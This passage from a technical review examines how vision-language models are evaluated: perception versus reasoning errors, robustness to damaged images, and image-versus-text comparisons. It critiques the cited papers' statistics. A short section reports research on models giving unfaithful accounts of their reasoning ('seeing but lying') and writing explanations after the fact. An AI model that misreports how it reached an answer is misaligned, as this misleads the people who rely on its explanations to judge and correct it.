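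Lucky guesses distort the labels in the other direction, because labellers look only at wrong answers. A model that misreads a Bongard-LOGO puzzle still has an even chance of choosing the right group, so the 32 perception errors on these puzzles suggest about 64 misread puzzles, half of them answered correctly by luck.

### Is the two-stage gain due only to better perception?

Wang and colleagues write that any gain from their two-stage method "can be attributed solely to the mitigation of the perception bottleneck". They argue that the first stage cannot reveal the rule because it describes each image separately.

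The error counts lend this some support. Of the puzzles on which the models got past the perception steps, the share solved fell from 55% to 50% on Mini-ARC and rose from 67% to 72% on ACRE. On Bongard-LOGO, after the correction for lucky guesses, it fell from 83% to 81%. In the formula, p rose and r hardly changed. But these estimates come from small samples and from labels that people assigned by reading the models' reasoning. The method also has features that could raise accuracy in other ways.

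The model still receives the images in the second stage, so a correct answer may not depend on the description. In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer from an image and a caption together, and found that it tended to ignore the caption if it had both too early in training. They prevented this by withholding the image for the first 40 training steps. An evaluator can also withhold the image in the second stage. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) uses a strict version, in which a VLM answers only simple factual questions about the image and refuses anything that needs inference, while a text-only model does the reasoning. Another control keeps the images but replaces the descriptions with those from a different puzzle. If accuracy still rises, the content of the descriptions cannot be the reason.

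The describing prompt focuses on objects, colours and shapes, so it also contains human hints about what matters. In an ARC puzzle, treating a group of cells as one object that can move or rotate is a large part of finding the rule. Wang and colleagues include these hints deliberately because they hypothesise that the puzzles favour human vision, but a hint that narrows down the possible rules helps with reasoning as well as seeing. Adding the same hint to the one-stage prompt, without any descriptions, would control for this. A description that lists the colour of every cell, row by row, would test the opposite case by giving the model all the visual information and no hint.

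The third difference is that the two-stage run uses more computation. A puzzle with three worked examples needs seven descriptions before the reasoning begins, so a fair one-stage run should get the same number of tokens, either as longer reasoning or as several attempts with a majority vote. Extra reasoning can raise accuracy even when the model writing the descriptions stays the same. When Endo and Yeung-Levy kept that model fixed and let the reasoner think step by step, accuracy on MMStar rose for reasoners of every size. But extra text isn't always enough, since their first two-stage system did worse than the VLM answering alone.

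None of these controls appears among Wang and colleagues' experiments. Better perception probably explains most of the gain, but "solely" goes beyond the evidence.

### How the categories shape the result

The line between seeing and reasoning depends partly on definition. *PDCR* (2026), which labels individual reasoning steps, counts a step as visual perception only if it takes new information from the image, so a step that repeats a bar's height from three lines earlier counts as reasoning. The labelling prompt in *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) treats every wrong count of objects as a perception error, although someone who sees all the objects can still lose track while counting.

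These choices matter a great deal for one of the largest sets of labelled errors, which comes from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and videos. Each answer is something the scene implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stopped running after a bus. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% right, compared with 93.1% for people.

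The researchers then sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 of the models. They labelled 53% as perception errors, 41% as errors in inferring what the scene does not show, and 5% as reasoning errors. The reasoning figure is low because the second group is counted separately, although working out a person's intention or an earlier event from visible clues is also reasoning in the ordinary sense. The benchmark's name for the whole task is "intuitive visual reasoning". The table regroups the same labels and leaves out the 0.6% of replies that gave no answer.

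| Grouping | Perception | Reasoning, including inference |
|---|---|---|
| Inference about what is not shown counts as reasoning | 53% | 46% |
| Same, but "missed the decisive cue" counts as perception | 74% | 25% |
| As in the first row, but judgements of size, fit and depth count as reasoning | 32% | 68% |

"Missed the decisive cue" is the most common cause of failure, at 21%, and Guo and colleagues classify it as an inference error. One of their experiments suggests that much of it is perception. When four models could crop, zoom and use other tools, these errors fell by 29%, from 154 to 110. Misidentified objects and people, which they classify as perception errors, fell by only 19%. The tools also gave the models more time to think, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of looking more closely.

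The way the benchmark was filtered also affects the share of each error type. Question writers had to discard any question that could be answered from a sharp close-up, which removes many plain perception problems. Perception errors still top the published list, but the percentages are weak evidence about the mix of errors on charts or documents.

A more serious problem is that Claude Opus 5 assigned the labels from the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, without the image or the tested model's reasoning. One question asks which side of a woman a child would face after turning 90 degrees to the right. GPT-6 Astra replied, "They would be facing towards the woman's left side." According to the reference answer, the child would not be facing her at all. The reply doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra misread which way the child was facing, or saw this correctly but worked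 out the turn wrongly.

Guo and colleagues also report that when five or more models fail the same question, the same cause accounts for a median of 80% of the failures, which they take as a sign of systematic weaknesses. But the labeller saw the same question and reference answer each time, and would tend to choose the same cause even if the models had failed for different reasons.

### Can models diagnose errors?

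In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how well models identify the type of an error when given the image and the whole chain of reasoning. They used GPT-5 to insert one error into each of 1,997 otherwise sound chains. The error could be a visual misreading, wrong knowledge, a misunderstood question or faulty reasoning.

| Who classified the errors | Correct type |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.5% |
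| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 43.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% |
| Human experts, low and high scores | 76.2% and 89.5% |

Random choice is too low a baseline here. Wrong knowledge makes up 44.1% of the planted errors, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored higher than three of the twelve models tested, including Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct.

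Natural errors are probably harder to classify than these cleaned-up cases. Shi and colleagues started with 10,000 chains, and experts rejected 61% of them in the first round because the reasoning was incoherent, the label was wrong or the error fitted more than one type. Real failures can also contain several mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 61% on the cleaned-up cases is a reason to be cautious about the labels in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. That paper's labeller was a newer model and had the correct answer, but it had to choose among eleven causes with much less evidence.

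When the models first had to decide whether a reasoning chain contained an error, the best score fell to 61.4%. Every chain contained one, so the test cannot measure how often a model would report an error in correct reasoning.

A correct diagnosis does seem useful. On 200 of the questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 82.5% correctly when it also received the faulty chain. Pointing out the faulty step raised this to 84.0%, and naming the type of error raised it to 90.5%. For Llama 4 Maverick, however, naming the type of error led to only two more correct answers than pointing out the step.

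### Does the written reasoning show the real cause?

Classifying a model's errors by reading its written reasoning assumes that the text records how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model correctly reads two bars in a chart, A as 37 and B as 52, but adds them to get 79. It then writes an explanation that fits this total: "A is 37, B is 42, the sum is 79." A labeller would record a misread bar, although the mistake was in the addition.

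*Journey Before Destination* (2025) shows examples of reasoning that misdescribes the image but reaches the right answer, and of reasoning that describes the image accurately but reaches a wrong one. These examples show that answer accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the written steps, but they don't establish whether the steps caused the answer.

*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) reviews research that distinguishes explanations made up to justify an answer already chosen from reasoning chains that look coherent but have no causal link to the answer. It also cites a study that found "seeing but lying", in which models score well on perception but give unfaithful accounts of their reasoning. Models can write convincing descriptions of images they never received, so a detailed description in the reasoning is weak evidence that the model used the image.

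An evaluator can check a suspected misreading by asking for the value of bar B several times, each in a new conversation. If the model answers 52 every time, the 42 in its explanation probably didn't come from misreading the bar. If it answers 42, it did misread the bar, though it might also have made a mistake in the addition.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) uses tests of this kind to diagnose why a model fails. Its questions ask for a fact about something in a picture, such as where an insect is native to. To count as recognising the insect, the model must answer yes to its correct name and no to three wrong names, which random answers would achieve about once in 16 tries. If the model recognises the insect but answers the original question wrongly, the researchers ask again with the name in the question. A correct answer means that the model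 had learned the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture. A second wrong answer suggests that it hasn't learned the fact.

In one example, a model places Mukden Palace in Beijing because it mistakes the building for the Forbidden City. In another, a model recognises a pale tussock moth but says it is native to the east coast of North America, when it comes from Asia and Europe. Both answers give a wrong location, and only the recognition test can distinguish the two kinds of error. The researchers warn that even these labels don't prove what caused an error, since it may have more than one source.

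The moth example also shows that the two-factor formula has no separate term for knowledge, so a missing fact lowers r and looks like bad reasoning. This particularly affects exam questions. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) inspected failures on *KMMMU*, a benchmark built from Korean examinations, and found that these failures often involved local knowledge, professional standards or the conventions for labelling a diagram. A model can read a diagram correctly and reason soundly but still give the wrong answer because it hasn't learned what a symbol means in Korea.

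## Whether staged or longer reasoning withstands damaged images

A model that reads a clean chart correctly may misread a blurred one, and describing the chart first could make that error more or less likely. An evaluator can test this by asking the same questions about clean and damaged images, with and without the description stage.

### The four-cell design

The table shows an invented result for 400 chart questions.

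| | Clean images | Damaged images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Two stages | 75% | 58% | 17 |

The interaction is the one-stage drop minus the two-stage drop:

I = (A₁,clean − A₁,damaged) − (A₂,clean − A₂,damaged)

A is accuracy, and the number beside it is the number of stages. A positive I means that describing the image first makes the model less sensitive to image damage. Here I = 15 − 17 = −2 points, so the two-stage version looks slightly more sensitive.

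Other scales reverse this result. The one-stage version loses 25% of its clean accuracy, and the two-stage version loses 23%. If both would get 30% right without the image, the one-stage version loses 50% of the accuracy the image adds, and the two-stage version loses 38%. The evaluator should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results and report all four accuracies. Someone choosing a version only for bad photographs needs just the accuracies on damaged images, where the two-stage version leads by 13 points.

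The interaction is harder to measure than a single drop because it combines the errors of four accuracies. To estimate its standard error, the evaluator calculates I for each question, scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by √n. If the damage changes the result on a quarter of the questions in each version, independently, the standard deviation is about 0.67 and the standard error 3.4 points. The 95% interval for the estimate of −2 points runs from about −9 to 5. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take about 700 questions.

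Both versions must receive the same damaged file, and the description must come from that file. To show where the damage takes effect, a further run can pair the damaged image with a description of the clean one. If accuracy recovers, most of the loss came from the description.

### Why staging might help or hurt

If a model correctly reads A as 37 and B as 52 from a damaged chart and writes those values down, the damage is unlikely to affect the addition, because the written text is not blurred. Writing values down also gives the model a chance to detect a misreading, such as a bar value above the top of the axis.

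But a description can also turn a doubtful reading into a definite one. If the top of bar B could be at 52 or 57 and the model writes 57, every later step uses that value. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-8B asserted that an erased object was present after it received its own mistaken box. In the two-factor formula, staging reduces the effect of damage only if the damage lowers p, the chance of a correct reading, by less than it would in one stage.

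### Cropping the image before answering

In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this design with a crop in place of the description. In their visual chain of thought, the model draws a box around the region most relevant to the question, and software crops the image to that region. The model then answers from both the crop and the whole image. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and VisCoT, each with and without the crop. They perturbed the images in 12 ways, using eight corruptions from ImageNet-C and four adversarial attacks on the vision encoder.

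Sensitivity, measured as the drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy, averaged 26.3% with the crop and 18.6% without it. Even so, the models were more accurate on damaged images with the crop than without it in 79 of 96 comparisons. The table averages the published accuracies over both models and all 12 perturbations.

| Images | Without crop, clean → damaged | Share lost | With crop, clean → damaged | Share lost |
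|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 58.0% → 61.0% | −5% | 76.0% → 69.0% | 9% |
| Scanned receipts | 9.5% → 6.0% | 37% | 33.9% → 21.6% | 36% |
| Other documents | 14.3% → 10.4% | 27% | 23.8% → 17.6% | 26% |
| Photographs with text | 54.0% → 43.7% | 19% | 64.8% → 44.9% | 31% |

The crop version lost more percentage points of accuracy on all four datasets, but it lost a larger share of its clean accuracy only on the birds and the photographs with text. Xu and colleagues write that it was more sensitive in 70 of the 96 comparisons, including all 24 on photographs with text, but their table shows 64 of 96 and 22 of 24. On receipts and other documents, the count is 23 of 48, about what chance would give.

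Sensitivity, the share of clean accuracy lost, is unreliable when clean accuracy is low. Without the crop, LLaVA got 9% of the receipt questions right, so each point it gained or lost changed its sensitivity by 11 percentage points. Under elastic distortion it happened to get 17% right, which gives a sensitivity of −88.9%. The published figures also contain errors. One table lists LLaVA's accuracy with crops on zoom-blurred receipts as 30%, but the sensitivity in another table implies 3%. If 3% is right, the share of accuracy that LLaVA with crops loses on receipts rises from 36% to 40%.

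The bird results are uncertain for a different reason. All the accuracies are even percentages, which suggests a test of only 50 questions. Without the crop, average accuracy was slightly higher on damaged images than on clean ones, so the low sensitivity may only mean that the models made little use of the images. A no-image baseline would settle this, but the study doesn't report one.

Xu and colleagues attribute the extra sensitivity to the crop. Accuracy fell more when damage made the model's boxes overlap less with the correct region. This fits the idea that an early misreading carries over into the answer, although damage could harm the box and the answer separately. In a further test at the strongest setting, they also damaged the crops. Accuracy fell by another 2 to 9 points in all 64 comparisons with ordinary corruptions. With the attacks, it rose in 14 of 32 comparisons, which is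 hard to explain.

Their repair adds Grounding DINO, an object detector that finds image regions matching a text. The software crops every region the detector marks with a confidence above 0.4 and also gives these crops to the model, so one misplaced box matters less. Accuracy on damaged images rose by about 6% on average, and often by more than 10% on documents. This gain doesn't show that the system became less sensitive to damage, because if the extra crops raise accuracy on clean images by as much, the drop stays the same.

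The results may not carry over to larger models. The VisCoT version in the study takes 224×224-pixel images, in which a receipt is barely legible, so the crop supplies detail that a higher-resolution model would already have. A stronger model should also place its boxes better on a damaged image. The general warning still seems sound, because any method that raises accuracy on clean images by using the image more is also more affected when the image is damaged.

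### Thinking models and chain-of-thought prompts

VLM-RobustBench tests longer reasoning without crops. Saxena and colleagues prompted two Qwen3-VL models to answer directly and to reason step by step. They also tested the separately trained "thinking" versions, which write out long reasoning by default. The table gives the average drop over all 133 settings. The drops for direct answers are calculated from the published relative errors and visual gains.

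| Model | Mode | MMBench, clean | Drop (points) | MMMU-Pro, clean | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Direct | 88.4% | 1.9 | 31.5% | −0.5 |
| | Step by step | 86.9% | 2.5 | 32.1% | 1.3 |
| | Thinking | 89.3% | 1.8 | 43.5% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Direct | 90.2% | 2.5 | 35.2% | 0.5 |
| | Step by step | 89.6% | 3.2 | 42.0% | 3.1 |
| | Thinking | 91.1% | 3.0 | 50.0% | 3.8 |

Longer reasoning barely changed the drop in accuracy caused by damaged images on MMBench. On MMMU-Pro it increased the drop by 1.8 to 3.3 points, but the thinking models were still far ahead on damaged images. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 46.2%, compared with 34.7% for direct answers. Step-by-step prompting gave a smaller advantage at 8 billion parameters and none at 4 billion.

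With thinking, the largest losses grew much more than the average ones. On MMMU-Pro, the two models lost 7.4 and 9.0 points in the worst setting when they answered directly, while their thinking versions lost 19.1 and 23.1 points. Both of the thinking versions' losses came from "upsample", the operation that may crop the picture.

A likely reason is that reasoning lets a model turn what it sees in a difficult diagram into a right answer, so the model depends more on the diagram. The published results for the thinking models don't include their visual gain, so this explanation is a guess. The differences in average drop also amount to at most 18 questions, and all the settings for a given model and mode share one clean run. Sun and colleagues' distractor study found a small effect in the other direction for ordinary corruptions. Neither result supports the idea that longer reasoning makes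 up for a damaged image.

### Returning to the image while reasoning

A long chain of reasoning may go wrong because the model stops consulting the image. Kang and colleagues studied this by measuring how much attention each written token pays to the image tokens. They call a sudden rise a visual revisit:

z_t = max(0, CMA_t − b_t) / b_t

CMA_t (cross-modal attention) is the attention from token t to the image, and b_t is its average over the previous 16 tokens. In a revisit, the model attends again to the same image tokens, so it receives no new pixels.

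To test whether revisits matter, they blocked attention to the image at these peaks in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on HallusionBench fell by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 1.2 points when they blocked attention to the image at random other positions. When they raised attention to the image in failed attempts, at points where a revisit would have been expected, they recovered 2.9 points. The peaks coincided 54.7% of the time with steps that people had marked as decisions, compared with 17.4% by chance.

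RECAP, their training method, uses revisits to decide which steps deserve credit for a correct answer. The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives every token in an answer the same credit. RECAP passes the final reward backwards through the tokens and shrinks it at each step by a factor

γ_t = γ_base + β(γ_max − γ_base) r_t

Here r_t is the strength of the revisit, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and β sets how much it counts. The reward shrinks less at a strong revisit, so the steps before it get more credit. The table compares the two methods for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HallusionBench.

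| Images | GRPO | RECAP | RECAP's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.8% | 66.6% | 3.8 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | 53.4% | 58.5% | 5.1 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 53.9% | 57.0% | 3.1 |
| 30% of patches hidden | 52.1% | 59.0% | 6.9 |
| Unrelated icon in a corner | 58.9% | 63.2% | 4.3 |

The interaction for each kind of damage is how much RECAP's lead changes from its lead on clean images. The lead grows by 3.1 points with hidden patches, 1.3 with noise and 0.5 with the icon, and shrinks by 0.7 with compression. Only the 3.1-point change is large enough to suggest real protection. Kang and colleagues write that the lead narrows under the strongest patch dropout, but in their table it is widest there and narrows under compression.

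The icon measures only 40×40 pixels and covers nothing relevant, so it is a much weaker test than the plausible distractors in Distract-Bench. RECAP did less well when a prominent object was misleading, such as a clock in a picture when the question is how many tables there are. Such cases made up about 15% of its remaining errors. RECAP also did not help on questions that need only a short answer, where the model does not reason long enough to lose track of the image.

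### Training models to withstand damage

The simplest remedy is to perturb the training images. In *Vision Matters*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) placed an unrelated picture beside the original, blended in 5–20% of another picture, or rotated the image by up to about 15 degrees. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on five datasets with three methods, and average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose in all 15 cases. They describe the gain as about 2 percentage points, but their table shows gains of 0.4 to 1.6 points, averaging 0.9. The 2% figure is closer to the relative improvement. The benchmark images were undamaged, so these gains don't measure robustness to damaged images.

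Damaging the training images more heavily can reduce accuracy. With a method that trains the model to prefer correct answers to wrong ones, heavy blur lowered average accuracy from 51.1% to 40.4%, presumably because the model learned to give confident answers that the image no longer supported. But when Li and colleagues used GRPO, training with extreme noise (a standard deviation of 300, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255) raised accuracy from 53.3% to 53.9%. As with Ye and colleagues' grey canvases, a model can improve on visual mathematics even if the training images show very little.

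Another approach trains a model on puzzles made from the images themselves, which need no human labels. In *SSL4RL*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for working out how far an image had been rotated, how its shuffled pieces fitted together, where a patch came from, or whether two altered views showed the same picture. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MMBench, with images damaged by random combinations of colour changes, greyscale, blur and horizontal flips.

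| Training puzzle | Clean | Damaged | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 66.8% | 6.2 |
| Rotation | 80.4% | 72.1% | 8.3 |
| Shuffled pieces | 77.8% | 70.8% | 7.0 |
| Position of a patch | 80.1% | 71.7% | 8.4 |
| Same picture or not | 69.3% | 59.9% | 9.3 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that their method makes the model more robust. Three of the four puzzles raised accuracy on damaged images, but all four also increased the drop in accuracy from clean to damaged images, as happened with the crops. Part of each drop may come from flips and greyscale that changed the right answer. The training also used images from MMBench itself, though not the answers to its questions, and this familiarity may have helped. The best puzzle raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on clean images only from 86.4% to 87.7%.

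Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, damage the visual tokens instead of the pixels. During training, they mix some tokens z_i with random noise ε_i,

z̃_i = (1 − τ_i) z_i + τ_i ε_i

where τ_i sets the amount of noise, and replace others with a blank token. The most noticeable parts of the picture get noise, which leaves some of their content in place, while the blanks go mainly to less important parts. The language model must then reconstruct the original visual features at one of its middle layers, in addition to answering the question. After training, the model runs exactly as before, at no extra cost. Parikh and colleagues report both higher accuracy and a smaller loss under moderate and severe corruptions modelled on ImageNet-C. A smaller loss is the evidence of robustness that the puzzle training lacks.

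A model can also learn to describe the evidence before it reasons. In *VTPerception-R1*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) first tested whether such descriptions help without further training. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B ready-made notes about each image raised its accuracy on MMMU from 46.9% to 48.3%, but asking it to write its own description lowered its accuracy to 44.0%. The 32-billion-parameter version improved slightly when it wrote its own descriptions, from 60.6% to 61.3%. These images were clean, and damage would probably make the smaller model's descriptions even worse.

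Their training therefore starts with examples that place a short description of the relevant evidence before the reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correct answers, for including the key visual and textual facts, and for reasoning that is consistent with those facts. Ding and colleagues report that this improves accuracy and robustness. A four-cell test of the trained model would show whether its descriptions stay accurate when the image is damaged.

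### Agents that crop and measure images

Newer models can use code to enlarge an image, raise its contrast or measure distances in pixels. In principle, this lets them undo some of the damage and check doubtful readings. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests this approach on 161 questions about scientific images. Each model attempts every question three times, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly all three times.

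Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. The models differed much more in how consistently they solved tasks than in how many they solved at least once. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks in at least one attempt, but Kimi solved only 45% of them in every attempt.

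One task asks for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot in a gel image of 412×409 pixels. The correct range is 40–50 kilodaltons (kDa). GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once, looked at it and answered correctly in six turns. Sonnet took 18 turns, measuring the reference bands and calculating a weight of about 48.7 kDa, which is also correct. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, with grids, reference lines and labelled pixels, but answered 50–70 kDa. It seems to have measured from the printed label "22", at about 53 kDa, instead of from the spot beside it, and to have carried this error through all its measurements.

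Artificial Analysis also found that more intelligent models tend to call fewer tools. A model with better vision may need less inspection, and any model may inspect an image more when the question is hard for it, so this finding doesn't show that inspection is useless. Comparing different models can't separate these explanations. Running one model with and without its tools, on clean and damaged versions of the same images, would show whether inspection helps and whether it helps more when the image is damaged.

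## Comparing answers from images with answers from text

An evaluator can also replace the image with text to see whether a failure comes from reading the image. For the chart with bars at 37 and 52, the text version is "A is 37 and B is 52". The comparison works only if both versions contain the same information, so the text must give both values and the chart's axis must be readable.

### GPT-4V on paired problems

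Zhang and colleagues, who introduced vision-depicting prompting, built six sets of paired problems for this comparison in 2023. They call a task translation-invariant if it keeps all the information needed to solve it when it moves from image to text or back. If f turns an image x into text, and g is a system that handles both forms equally well, then

g(x) = g(f(x))

An equation is suitable for comparing answers from images and text because the typed formula contains everything in its picture. Tasks that are unsuitable for this comparison, such as counting the objects in a photograph, are called translation-variant.

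GPT-4V received each problem once as text and once as an image, in separate sessions. The consistency score is the share of problems for which both answers were right or both were wrong. The table's last column is not in the paper. It gives the highest consistency score GPT-4V could get with its accuracies on text and images, which is 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies.

| Problems | Text | Image | Consistency | Highest possible |
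|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Equations, limits and series | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| State machines | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Common-sense questions with a photograph (translation-variant) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Zhang and colleagues take the low score on word problems as a sign that the model handles vision and language separately. But with accuracies of 0.96 from text and 0.54 from images, the highest possible score was 0.58, which is what they report. Beyond the accuracy gap, the score shows only that GPT-4V solved no problem as an image that it missed as text.

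The score for equations is more informative because, together with the two accuracies, it implies that GPT-4V solved about 50% of the problems in both formats, 30% only as text and 8% only as images. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. An evaluator can measure that variation by asking the typed question twice, then compare the agreement between text and image with the agreement between the two text runs.

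Because GPT-4V copied out 87% of the equations correctly, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gaps come mainly from its reasoning, not from misreading. In their own data, however, misreading may explain nearly half of the drop in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.58. By the earlier estimate, copying errors alone would lower accuracy from 0.80 to about 0.70, which is 10 of the 22 points. The estimate is rough, because the equations that are easiest to read may also be the easiest to solve.

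The state-machine problems show coloured nodes joined by arrows and ask which colour comes up after a number of steps. The published samples have four or five options and tell the model to answer without explanation. Guessing would get 20–25% right, so accuracies of 29% and 25% are weak evidence of how well the model handles either form. It got about 16% of the problems right in both forms, whereas independent guesses at those accuracies would give 7%. The model may have followed the arrows in a few easy cases, or it may just have favoured the same options both times.

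The drop from 0.80 to 0.67 in the last row isn't surprising, because the text can name something that the model has to recognise in the image. In one pair, the text asks where people might be doing jumping jacks, while the image version shows the exercise and asks where they might be "doing this". The result still surprised the researchers, because a photograph often contains more than the text it replaces.

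### Grids as pictures and as numbers

ARC puzzles suit this comparison because a grid of coloured cells can be written as rows of digits without losing information. ConceptARC is an easier variant of ARC, with 480 tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". People solve these puzzles from pictures, and some researchers had argued that it was unfair to compare people with a model that received digits, since a model that could see the grids might do better.

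*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) tested GPT-4 on text and GPT-4V on images, using the 48 simplest tasks. GPT-4 solved 69% of them, while GPT-4V solved 25%, or 23% when the prompt included a worked example. People solved 95%. GPT-4V could not reliably turn a picture of a grid into digits, so the researchers let it describe the output grid in words instead, which should have made the image version easier, if anything.

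The gap was even larger for the reasoning models of 2025. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on all 480 tasks, with and without the ability to run Python code.

| Model | Text | Image | Text, with Python | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 29.2% |
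| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 55.0% | 6.9% |

People got 73% right from images on their first try. From text, o3 did slightly better than that.

A row written as text, such as [0, 0, 3, 3, 0], gives the model the number of cells, their boundaries and their colours. From a picture, the model has to find the cell borders and count the cells itself, and Beger and colleagues found that models often got the grid size wrong. Python helped o3 most, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to measure the picture.

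People presumably find the tasks harder as digits than as images. A red square on a black background stands out at once, whereas in rows of numbers a reader has to pick out the 3s and line them up from one row to the next. Beger and colleagues point out that nobody has tested this on ConceptARC.

The models found the rule in more of the image tasks than their low scores suggest. Each model also had to state the rule in words. With images and Python, o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Part of this gap may come from the answer format, because the models had to write the output as digits even when the input was a picture, while people drew their answers in a grid editor.

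The digits also give the colours an order that the picture lacks, although the numbering is arbitrary. In a task about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. About 27% of o3's correct grids from text came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain, because about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids could not be classified.

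The original tasks have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) provide 1,600 new tasks, each with ten test inputs. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right from text. Every model solved all ten inputs on fewer than 24% of the tasks. They did not test the models on images, but a short program generates each task, so an evaluator could draw the same grids as pictures.

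### Captions in place of images

In *Vision Matters*, a study mainly about training with perturbed images, Li and colleagues compared text-only models given a caption of each figure with multimodal models given the figure itself. On MathVision, a set of competition problems, the text-only QwQ (32 billion parameters) scored 42.7 with captions, while the multimodal QvQ (72 billion) scored 35.6 with the images.

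A caption contains less information than the image, so Li and colleagues argue that a good multimodal model should do at least as well as a language model of similar ability that is given the caption instead. A multimodal model that does worse is probably failing to use information in the image. Their full results support this argument less strongly than the MathVision results alone.

| Model | Picture supplied as | MathVision | MathVista | MathVerse | We-Math |
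|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | nothing | 24.3 | 26.5 | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | caption | 28.5 | 56.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | image | 25.4 | 65.4 | 42.7 | 64.8 |
| QwQ-32B | nothing | 37.7 | 30.7 | 34.5 | 38.4 |
| QwQ-32B | caption | 42.7 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 63.3 |
| QvQ-72B | image | 35.6 | 69.2 | 52.8 | 65.3 |

QwQ scored 37.7 on MathVision with neither image nor caption, which is more than QvQ scored with the images, so QwQ is probably better at this kind of mathematics. The two models differ in size and training, so their scores can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of reasoning ability. Across the four benchmarks and two pairs of models, captions gave the higher score in three comparisons and images in five. On MathVista, where the pictures matter most, scores with images were about 8 points higher in both pairs.

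The 3,940 test items in MathVerse are mostly plane and solid geometry problems, presented in versions that differ in how much of the information is in the text and how much is in the diagram. Averaging over all the items hides the effect of moving information into the diagram, so it is better to report each version separately.

A better test of Li and colleagues' idea uses the same model throughout. When Ding and colleagues ran such a test on MathVerse problems, Qwen3-VL-8B did worse when working from its own description of the image than from the image itself.

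### One problem in two notations

Captions leave things out, but some fields have an exact notation for what their pictures show. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses four such fields. It presents a chess position as a board or a line of letters and digits (FEN), a molecule as a structural diagram or a SMILES string, a tune as sheet music or ABC notation, and a network as a drawing or a table of 0s and 1s. The benchmark has 3,200 questions with four options each, and 21 models answered them in both forms.

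| Field | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, image | Claude Opus 4.1, text | Claude Opus 4.1, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% | 74.6% | 80.6% | 71.8% |
| Chemistry | 91.0% | 75.8% | 94.5% | 85.1% |
| Music | 80.6% | 34.3% | 58.1% | 34.8% |
| Networks | 79.1% | 68.4% | 97.4% | 39.4% |
| Average | 80.4% | 63.2% | 82.7% | 57.8% |

GPT-5's gap averaged 17 points but varied widely by subject. It read chess boards slightly better than FEN, but its accuracy on sheet music was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Tang and colleagues write that models often do as well or slightly better with images in both chess and chemistry. That is fair for chess, where more than half of the models did better with the board, but in chemistry only two of the 21 did better with the diagram.

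They also count how often a model gives the same answer to both versions, and they compare this with the agreement expected by chance. If a and b are the two accuracies and wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong options, the chance level is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3

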